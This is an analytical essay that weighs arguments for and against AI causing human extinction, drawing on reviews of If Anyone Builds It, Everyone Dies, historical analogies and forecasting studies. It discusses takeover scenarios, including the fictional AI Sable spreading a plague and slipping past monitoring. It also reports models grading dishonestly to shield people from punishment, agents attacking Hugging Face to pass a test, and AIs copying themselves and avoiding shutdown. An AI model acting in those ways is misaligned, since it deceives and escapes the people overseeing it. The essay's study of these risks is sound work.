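The second premise requires that capable AI have goals and that those goals be the wrong ones. Changing Lanes disputed the first part, which the book defends in a chapter of roughly 2,500 words using the example of a self-driving taxi. A taxi that memorises the route to the airport is useless in any other city, so developers train it to map the streets and plan for itself. According to the book, this general ability involves something like wanting to arrive. The reviewer replied that the taxi would drive round a closed road because its programming leads to that output, which is also why a chess program protects its queen. The example doesn't show that the taxi would resist someone who tried to change its destination.

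Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in a weak sense, though. They would say that a chess program wants to win because it acts that way, and that it can beat everyone without really desiring anything. So they don't have to show that AI *really* wants things, but they do have to show that it will pursue its aims in many situations and protect those aims from change. The taxi example doesn't show this. Grace found the same gap between a household robot that tidies reliably and a system that looks for new ways to get what it is after.

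When Changing Lanes republished the review in 2026, the reviewer had partly changed their mind because of an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When the researchers said instead that a positive grade would get the author punished, the models gave the same transcripts positive grades 3 percent of the time. The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing their answers based on the consequences they expected, which was a step towards having a goal, though not yet a goal. A commenter thought an attack on the AI company Hugging Face was a clearer case, because the AI agents responsible were trying to pass a test.

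The grading experiment fills part of the gap, since a system that only judged the transcripts would have given the same grades both times. But the models were apparently trying to spare someone from punishment, which is a very human motive. So the result is evidence that AI will have goals and, if anything, slight evidence against those goals being alien. It doesn't show a model protecting its goals from change.

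On whether the goals will be wrong, the critics mostly attack the comparison with evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer was watching evolution, ready to pause it and run tests. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt, agrees with most of the book's first part but thinks it leaves out a number of differences between evolution and training. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose review Harms quotes at length, gives a 70 percent chance that ordinary training, which rewards a model for answers people like, will avoid catastrophic misalignment. He thinks developers can use this training in many different situations and punish the worst behaviour most heavily.

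The supplement contains an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might care instead about bright colours, approving looks from its owner, or moving its arm smoothly. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter. Harms sees some hope because developers, unlike evolution, can plan their training with future changes in mind. But he doubts they will have the foresight to prepare an AI for technologies nobody has invented yet, just as evolution didn't prepare people for condoms. He also thinks that training on human approval would reproduce the errors of the people who approve, so slaveholders who trained an AI this way would have got one that argued for slavery.

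The barn example is better than the comparison with evolution because it explains why good behaviour in training doesn't reveal what a system cares about. But it shows only that the system's goals are uncertain. To conclude that those goals will almost certainly be deadly, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that most of the goals training might produce are too far from human values for people to survive. In Grace's terms, the remaining gap is whether *d* is greater than *t*, rather than whether it is greater than zero.

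### A world without humans

Transformer criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for never explaining why humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might serve human aims better. Arnold considers a similar objection, that even a slightly kind AI would spare humanity because it would give up very little by doing so. He replies that the AI would lose the resources of many galaxies if it didn't use up the Earth as fast as possible. He puts the chance that kindness would prevent an extremely bad outcome at no more than about 9 percent.

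*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also responds to the hope that AI might keep people as pets. It says that people keep dogs, not wolves, and that we should imagine what humans might become if an AI bred them in the same way. This supports the claim that any survivors would have no control over their future, which is also an extreme outcome, but not the claim that everyone dies. The same is true of the monkey example, since the monkeys survive but have no say in what happens to their forests. Arnold separates the two outcomes in his own estimates. If someone built the kind of AI the book describes, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that everyone would die and an 80 percent chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

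So the replies leave the literal title open and make a better case for permanent loss of control.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

Kraus thinks it is unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, because intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, but the company that built it does no real safety testing. Sable later starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects AI. Kraus thinks people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. The company could have protected the model from theft, laboratories could have tightened their security, and cheap language models could have monitored Sable's messages for signs of malice.

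Billions of other capable AI agents might also be around to resist a takeover. The authors answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment might prevent this.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 20 percent chance that a superintelligence could not defeat humanity. He thinks it might have to run experiments that people would notice, or there might be no cheap technology that could kill everyone. He argues that John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world. Harms replies that an AI would not be like one brilliant man, because it could copy itself almost instantly, control machines, earn money and get people to help it. In January 2026 Bentham's Bulldog raised his probability that AI could win from 70 to 80 percent, after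 learning that an AI model could probably run on a PC. This raised his overall estimate of disaster only from about 2.3 to 2.6 percent.

Arnold avoids most of this dispute by taking the "it" in the title to mean AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity. The fourth premise is then almost true by definition, like the last premise of Dung's argument. But this moves the gap into the definition, because a reader who shares Kraus's doubts can now doubt that anyone will build such an AI, or that the first superhuman systems will qualify.

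### Only one try

In a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains the fifth premise as a gap between before and after. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so developers can test their ideas on it. After, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Methods that developers could test only on the weak system have to work on the strong one the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to space probes, whose faults often show up only after launch.

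Collier thinks the book's premise that people get only one shot depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that the book gives no argument for one. If AI improves continuously, even quite quickly, she expects people to get more than one shot. Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the speed doesn't matter. He gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth, with time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything we already know about spacecraft would help, but a miss would still kill everyone. In the same way, he thinks present alignment research is relevant but insufficient. A commenter on the post answered that the crux was probably whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot, and that Harms's framing "smuggles in a lot".

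Harms is right that losing to an AI that can defeat humanity would be final, however slowly it arrived. But a first parachute jump also gives no second chance if everything fails, and nearly everyone survives it because the lessons instructors learned from earlier jumps still apply. A single try is likely to fail only if too little of what was learned in practice applies to it. How much applies depends on how different the new AI is from the old, so part of Collier's objection stands. Kraus similarly complains that the book doesn't explain why there should be such a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to win.

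In the comments on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill accepted that the authors mean "insufficient" but asked how they can be so sure. The work might include help from AI of roughly human ability, and developers might gain time by controlling misaligned systems or making deals with them. MacAskill saw no argument that all of this must fall short. According to a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reply, he had also argued that developers can test models in a wide variety of environments. The commenter answered that developers can't test them in the environments that matter.

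Another commenter reversed MacAskill's question and asked why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. MacAskill does need to give some answer, because he has put the risk from AI at between 1 and 10 percent, which makes him at least 90 percent confident of avoiding it. But someone who has no idea whether the work will be enough shouldn't be 99 percent confident either way.

The authors doubt that AI can help with alignment. They say that a system able to find a solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Harms quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people argued for ten years about whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano, both honest humans, and would do worse with an AI that might be lying. This is a good reason not to accept an AI's word, but a weaker reason to think that AI can't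 help with smaller tasks whose results people can check.

In the comments on *The title is reasonable*, Greenblatt estimated the risks of having AI do this work. He imagined a company that devotes 5 percent of its resources to preventing an AI takeover and eventually builds AI good enough to be handed all its safety work. He put the risk of disaster from that first handover at about 70 percent if the company uses those resources as he expects, and about 25 percent if it uses them ideally. If the handover went well, he gave an 80 percent chance that these systems could keep their successors safe. He called the calculation oversimplified, and later thought that one of the figures behind the 70 percent was too pessimistic. Even so, his estimates show that someone can consider the authors' confidence unjustified and still be very worried.

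The replies show that the last try is final, but the claim that it will almost certainly fail is still open.

### A defender and a moderate critic

Arnold and Bentham's Bulldog disagree much more about some premises than about others.

| | Arnold | Bentham's Bulldog |
|---|---|---|
| Premises both accept | AI that could defeat humanity is possible, and would win if it tried | Such AI is 90 percent likely to be built at some point, and 80 percent likely to be able to win |
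| Where they part | Present methods, even with help from AI, probably won't make it safe | 70 percent chance that ordinary training is enough; if not, 70 percent chance that better methods are |
| Credence in disaster if someone builds it | 60 percent that everyone dies; 80 percent for an unrecoverable catastrophe | About 7 percent |

The 7 percent is adjusted from Bentham's Bulldog's own figure of 2.6 percent, which allows for a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds such AI and a 60 percent chance that people shut dangerous AI down after a frightening near miss. Harms objects that neither possibility counts against the claim that superintelligence would kill people if they built it. Leaving both out gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7 percent.

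If Bentham's Bulldog were as pessimistic about alignment as the book's defenders and gave each of his two alignment steps a 10 percent chance of working, his estimate would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65 percent, which is between Arnold's two figures. So nearly all of their disagreement is about whether developers can give AI safe goals, and arguing about plagues or nanotechnology would do little to settle it.

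Harms also accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. He complains that the two alignment steps rely on some of the same methods, such as training in many different situations. If those methods have failed at the first step, they can't count in favour of success at the second. Lowering the estimated chance of success at the second step from 70 to 30 percent would raise the risk from 7 to about 17 percent. This is a large correction, but the result is still far from the book's conclusion.

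### Rejecting the conclusion or only the confidence

Kraus rejects only the authors' confidence. He gives no probability of his own and says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Collier thinks the authors fail to make their case, but she seriously worries about superintelligence herself. She recommends Yudkowsky's old blog posts as a coherent version of the argument, though she disagrees with it. Bentham's Bulldog and MacAskill reject the book's extreme conclusion, but both think the danger is serious enough to need a large response.

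These positions are easy to confuse. Bensinger had taken MacAskill's short review to mean that MacAskill wasn't too worried and thought things were basically going well. In a conversation reproduced under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shlegeris told him that this was wrong. Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident, and said MacAskill seemed to mostly agree with the parts of MIRI's view that mattered most to Bensinger. Shlegeris answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a much stronger claim, which he thought they had failed to justify, so it was reasonable for reviewers to respond to that claim.

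Harms defends Yudkowsky and Soares by saying that their book is a short introduction for the general public. He thinks any non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as they are has probably made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone that confident. Their own pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. The book's supplement, for example, describes workshops MIRI ran with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, on how to build AI that lets people correct its mistakes. Nobody came up with a really good idea. Arnold thinks the book itself should have mentioned this, since readers will want to know why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident.

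This is a fair answer to reviewers who complain that the book leaves out their favourite objection. But giving it means conceding that the book's arguments alone don't justify the authors' confidence, and that much of the rest of that confidence comes from experience readers can't examine. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote under Arnold's post that a probability of more than 20 percent was highly defensible, but that more than 98 percent was extremely hard to defend for something so complex and unknown.

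The workshops' failure is only weak evidence for the higher figure. They would probably have failed if alignment is nearly impossible with present knowledge, but they could easily have failed if it is merely hard, and the authors admit that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. Suppose the workshops had a 95 percent chance of failing if alignment is nearly impossible and a 70 percent chance if it is merely hard. A reader who began with equal odds on the two possibilities should then raise the probability that alignment is nearly impossible to about 58 percent.

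## Whether the lack of a complete argument counts against an extreme conclusion

TAG's inference began with the claim that no article is both cogent and concludes that AI will probably kill everyone. Leonard Dung's 2024 paper looks like a counterexample. It concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Dung thinks this would most likely happen through extinction. He deliberately didn't settle for the easier claim that there is a non-negligible chance of disempowerment. The paper defines its terms, numbers its premises and discusses eight objections.

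Dung shared TAG's complaint about the literature and thought the objections had been poor too. Critics looking for an argument to refute mostly found blog posts, and academics get little credit for refuting those.

A critic can still call the paper incomplete, and Dung himself admits some of the gaps. His third premise is that someone will build a misaligned version. The obvious reply is that some alignment method will work, but he writes that he has no space to discuss particular methods. On the first premise, he answers people who doubt that anyone can build such AI, but not people who doubt that it could overpower humanity, because it seems clear to him that it could. Grace's doubts about the step from intelligence to power apply to this last claim.

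The word "capable" also creates a problem for the argument. Dung expects that once one group can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, many others soon can, and a careless one will eventually build a misaligned system. But by then the careful groups may have powerful systems of their own. An AI that could defeat humanity as it is today might not be able to defeat a humanity defended by those systems, in which case it would not be "capable" in Dung's strict sense. Dung does consider the possibility that aligned AI will protect people, but he finds it relatively unlikely because it requires, among other things, that alignment be fairly easy and the first developers be responsible. He may be right, but a reader who finds it more likely should be less sure of the conclusion.

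His reasons are also weaker than his premises. He says only that readers should give the first premise "a significant probability", and on the fourth he allows that AI systems might acquire tendencies that hold them back from seeking power. These reasons support a moderate conclusion better than the unqualified prediction he ends with.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that writers also tend to skip the step from AI systems seizing vast amounts of power to humanity being disempowered. Much of the discussion tries to show only that AI might soon seize such power. Dung doesn't skip this step, since his premises are about disempowerment from the start, but much of his evidence is about how capable AI will become.

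Bensinger's argument in reply to Chalmers has larger gaps, and he points out most of them. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he says that MIRI has never written a canonical account of why it expects such AI to be very powerful, and that he doesn't think it has written a central argument that breakthroughs won't come in time. One premise is that if breakthroughs are very unlikely, three "strong defaults" make ruin very likely, and he calls this "fairly obvious at a glance". If someone doubts that the defaults are strong enough in combination, he suggests stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough. That only moves the gap into the three premises that use the phrase. His last premise is that breakthroughs very likely won't come, but in support he writes that he "weakly" predicts none. He adds that the premise is stronger than he needs, since a breakthrough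 might not be enough to prevent catastrophe.

TAG's claim is therefore too strong, because Dung's paper is clear, gives reasons and reaches the extreme conclusion, even if a reader finds the reasons insufficient. It is still true that neither of these texts, the two most explicit attempts, is complete, but that is a narrower claim.

### How much the absence matters

The absence of an argument is evidence against a conclusion only if someone would be more likely to have produced the argument if the conclusion were true.

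Suppose a reader gives an extreme outcome a 20 percent chance. If no such outcome is coming, a complete argument for one would have to contain a mistake that nobody could find, so let the chance that no such argument exists be 98 percent. If the outcome is coming, let the chance that nobody has managed to write a complete argument yet be 80 percent. The reader's new credence is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 0.16 / 0.944,

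or about 17 percent. If a complete argument would be fairly easy to write when the outcome is coming, so that the 80 percent should be 30, the credence falls to 7 percent.

Neither figure amounts to believing the claim is false. To bring the reader down to 1 percent, the 80 percent would have to be about 4 percent, which means TAG would have to be about 96 percent sure that somebody would have written a complete argument for doom by now if it were coming.

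The reader also has to avoid counting the same gaps twice. Someone who gave the extreme conclusion a 40 percent chance because of Dung's paper, and lowered it to 20 percent after noticing the paper's gaps, has already accounted for them. The only further evidence against the conclusion is that nobody else has made a better argument.

The same test applies to optimism. Nobody seems to have published a complete argument that advanced AI will be safe, though people have good reasons to want one. If such an argument would be missing with 80 percent probability when AI is going to be safe, and 98 percent when it isn't, its absence offsets the absence of a complete argument for extreme risk, and the reader's estimate returns to 20 percent.

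### What makes a complete argument likely

People have been discussing the danger seriously for about twenty years, but few of them were trying to write a complete argument. Bensinger, for example, says MIRI is much more interested in changing the prospects for a breakthrough than in describing them. Chalmers asked for premises and a conclusion in 2023, and anyone who could supply a convincing version has had an audience since then, so the continued lack of one should count for a little more than it used to, though still not much. If a complete argument had a 3 percent chance of appearing each year when doom is coming, and almost no chance otherwise, ten more years without one would lower a reader's probability of doom from 20 percent to about 16.

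The difficulty of the subject probably matters more. To complete Dung's argument, someone would need to know what goals training will give to systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can't reliably read the goals of existing systems, so the argument would have this gap whether or not doom was coming. A missing premise would count against the conclusion if a week of experiments could confirm it but years had passed without anyone doing so.

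The lack of a cogent argument would count more against doom than the lack of a complete one, because a cogent argument is much easier to write. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that nobody would have written a cogent argument for doom if doom was coming, and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. A reader who put doom at 20 percent would then drop to 4 percent on learning that no cogent argument exists. TAG's conclusion depends on something like this calculation, but Dung's paper makes it hard to say that nothing cogent exists. The chance that nobody would have written a complete argument, even if doom was coming, looks much closer to 80 percent than to 30, and may be higher than 80.

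### Szilard's missing element

Earlier alarming claims show how gaps in an argument can close. In September 1933, newspapers quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford as saying that anyone who talked of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale was talking moonshine. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was thinking this over on a walk through London when he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

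Szilard didn't know whether there was such an element. He suspected beryllium, because according to the published masses it should have been able to break apart and release a neutron. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. He wanted to test all 92 elements, but the physicists he spoke to weren't enthusiastic. One of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with anything so fantastic in England, though he might in Russia. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. An early version of the application gave uranium and thorium as examples of unstable elements that might work. In December 1938, after ruling out indium, he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

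A few weeks later he learned that uranium splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. He wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, but Enrico Fermi responded "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. In March 1939, separate experiments by Szilard, Fermi and a French team found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

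Szilard's argument had one obvious gap, but he could say exactly what would fill it, and a measurement in 1939 filled it. Until then, it was reasonable for physicists to doubt him, because he had described a condition without finding anything that met it. Someone who concluded in 1938 that five years of failure made a chain reaction less likely would have been wrong, even though their reasoning was good.

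His other predictions held up too. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the conclusions of Grace's study of him, credits him with foreseeing a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Nobody had separately checked those conclusions. None of these predictions was of human extinction, however.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Second World War, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that a fission bomb might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the bomb project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe later said he hadn't believed it "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

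The fear had the kind of gap that Grace found in arguments that rely on forces of unknown strength. Nitrogen nuclei in hot air can react and release energy, which heats more air. But hot air also radiates energy away, so the reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses energy.

Emil Konopinski compared the gains with the losses and concluded that the reaction would die out. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reports that further calculations by Bethe and Teller appeared to confirm this before the first bomb test. Even so, the flash of the test lasted so long that the administrator James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

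Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. Where they were uncertain, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a very high rate. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extremely high temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures, and that a further kind of energy loss would then help to stop the reaction.

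In this case known physics was enough to complete the argument, and the result contradicted the fear of ignition. The argument still had gaps, and the report ends by calling more work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. But these gaps mattered less than usual because the report had mostly filled them with assumptions that overstated the likelihood of ignition. Nobody has found a comparable way to show that people would survive AI even under assumptions that exaggerate its dangers.

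Despite his disbelief, Bethe (1946) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the concern was "very well taken" and needed examining in great detail.

LA-602 stayed classified until 1973. Later that decade, an essay in the same magazine revived the fear, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The full calculation therefore existed for 27 years before the public could read it. The lack of a public argument is weaker evidence that none exists when the people who could write it have reasons to keep it secret. Secrecy probably explains little about the lack of a complete argument for AI doom, because the people who predict it have published a great deal.

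### Four decades of nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* in the journal *Science*. They argued that after a large nuclear war, smoke and dust would block most sunlight, and temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. In the same issue, biologists wrote that they couldn't rule out human extinction.

The climate model had only one dimension, height, so it couldn't show winds spreading the smoke unevenly or oceans warming the land. It was also unclear how much smoke burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models gave much milder cooling. They wrote that the global apocalyptic conclusions now had a vanishingly low probability, though they still expected serious effects.

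In 2007 Alan Robock and two colleagues used a newer model and assumed that 150 million tonnes of smoke would enter the upper atmosphere. In their simulation, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it far above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The global average temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and stayed low for years. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires themselves in a war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others objected that the simulated area contained too little fuel. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and still found large uncertainties about the fires and the smoke.

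Better models of nuclear winter filled the gaps about winds and oceans, first making the danger look smaller and then larger. The gap about smoke remains because researchers can't test it by burning a modern city. A reader who dismissed nuclear winter in 1986 because the argument was incomplete would have been right that it was incomplete, but would have had to reconsider the dismissal in 2007.

### Why three cases give no base rate

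One of these fears was justified, one was mistaken and one is unresolved. People remember such cases for their drama, and advocates choose the ones that suit them, so these three don't show how often incomplete arguments for alarming claims are right. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells Szilard's story in "When Leo Szilard Saw the Future", and a sceptic would prefer the story about the atmosphere. Hardly anyone writes about the alarming ideas that scientists quickly dropped.

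Ord (2022) warns that developing a world-changing technology is partly a matter of chance, so the history of the atomic bomb might have gone differently. He compares that history to another traveller's account of a nearby land, which can alert people to dangers but can't serve as a map.

The cases are more useful for showing what it takes to fill a gap. Szilard needed a measurement, and the physicists who worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere needed a calculation. The case for AI doom is more like the case for nuclear winter, because researchers can test parts of it but can't run the decisive experiment. An argument like this can stay incomplete for decades whether or not its conclusion is true.

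### Whether moderate conclusions deserve more trust

TAG found the overviews that stop short of predicting doom more cogent. Their task is easier because a weaker conclusion allows much more doubt in each step. Dung's five premises must each be about 98 percent likely to guarantee a 90 percent chance of disempowerment, but only about 63 percent likely to guarantee a 10 percent chance.

The claim that the chance of doom is at least 10 percent is safer than the claim that it is at least 90 percent, because the second implies the first. But the claim that the chance is about 10 percent rules out both 90 percent and 0.1 percent, so it needs reasons against both. A reader who starts at 0.1 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 to reach 10 percent, and further evidence with a ratio of 81 to get from there to 90 percent. For this reader, moving to the moderate conclusion takes stronger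 evidence than moving from it to the extreme one.

People may also pick a middling number only because they are reluctant to give an extreme one, in which case readers can learn little about the evidence from it.

Strong confidence that doom won't happen is also an extreme position. A person who puts the chance at 0.1 percent is 99.9 percent sure of avoiding it. Airline passengers can reasonably be that sure of landing safely, because millions of earlier flights have. There is no such record for superintelligence, so the sceptic has to rely on a prior from some other class of events, or on arguments for safety that also have gaps.

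TAG's observation that careful writers keep stopping short of predicting doom is only weak evidence for a moderate conclusion. They may stop short because the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. But they may also worry that predicting doom would damage their reputation, and people who are certain of doom may have little patience for writing a balanced overview.

### Distrusting arguments one can't refute

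Some readers can't find anything wrong with an argument for doom and still don't believe it. Scott Alexander defended this kind of response in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees who would accept a valid argument if they disliked its conclusion. Alexander thought people who refused to accept such arguments were often wise. He had read fringe books about ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. In the 2019 repost, he says that if someone gave him a good argument for a new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he would agree that it made complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

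This is correct by Bayes' theorem if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. But the ratio depends on the reader. Suppose two people start at 5 percent, and each would find a true argument convincing 90 percent of the time. If the first would also be convinced by 60 percent of false arguments, a convincing argument should move that person only to about 7 percent. If the second would be convinced by just 10 percent of false arguments, it should move that person to about 32 percent.

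Most people are probably closer to the 60 percent when they read about AI doom, because the arguments are long and abstract and concern systems nobody has seen. It doesn't help much that an argument seems to have survived criticism, because people who reject an early step often stop reading there, which may leave few critics for the later steps.

But learned helplessness gives TAG's conclusion little support. A reader who can't tell whether an argument is good can't reliably tell whether a gap in it is fatal either. Alexander could defer to mainstream historians, who broadly agree about the Bronze Age. AI researchers don't agree about extinction, and their median answer in the latest survey was 10 percent, so a reader who defers to them reaches a moderate conclusion.

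The habit would also be harmful if everyone had it. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls being impressed as a teenager by claims that certain underwater ruins came from a lost civilisation. He looked up what sceptics had to say and found mockery, accusations of racism and reminders that no mainstream historian agreed, but no information about the ruins themselves. So he learned to scuba dive and went to look.

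Most readers cannot test a claim about superintelligence, so it is reasonable for them to doubt some arguments they cannot refute. Researchers who can test part of the case have less excuse for stopping at doubt. In early 1939, Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was unlikely, but he had a laboratory and did the experiment anyway.

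## What studies show about who is persuaded and by what

Researchers can study whether an argument persuades people by asking what they believe before and after they hear it. Whether it should persuade them is a separate question, which depends on how well its premises support its conclusion. People sometimes accept bad arguments and reject good ones, so these studies can't show how likely an extreme outcome is. They can help explain why people reject the extreme conclusion, and whether gaps in the argument are the main reason.

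### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants were either experts on these subjects or superforecasters. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they had four stages of discussion and incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts knew the subjects and the superforecasters knew how to forecast, so working in teams and competing for money should have led them to similar answers.

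The two groups ended up far apart on AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Both estimates are so low that even the median expert would have rejected a confident prediction of extinction.

Nobody can check those two figures yet, but 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate on these overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent, according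 to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

If we treat each group as a single forecaster, these results favour the experts by likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. Their product, about 17, overstates the evidence for the experts because the same improvement in language models raised all three scores. Someone who was wrong about how soon a model would pass a mathematics test could also still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

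### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI studied the same disagreement more closely through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

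The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their estimates.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group had begun its own summary with that point.

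The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to close the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

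This is less of a failure than it sounds, because nobody can consistently expect the answer to one question to change their estimate much. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and would raise that to 1 percent after a positive finding, can give the finding at most a 10 percent chance. If she thought it more likely, her present estimate would already be too low. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if one question could be expected to settle most of the dispute, the groups would probably disagree less to begin with.

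The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. Some popular topics of public debate, such as the economic effects of AI over the next few years, mattered little to either group. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. Filling a gap in the case with a measurement would therefore probably have changed more of their minds than filling it with better reasoning.

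### Where the rest of the gap comes from

The groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

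The sceptics put the chance that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. That question covered major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the answers aren't comparable with the estimates for 2100. But they show that most of these sceptics did not think AI was safe, and thought instead that trouble would come slowly.

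Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and drove others extinct. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. One commenter wondered whether the concerned group trusted long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another thought the group had to rely on them, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the record.

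A third commenter, whose conclusion was similar to TAG's, wrote that failing to move a group of clever people with good forecasting records anywhere near your view is an extremely strong sign that your argument isn't good enough. He added that people who work on AI safety have a motive to believe they are among the most important people in history, while the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds.

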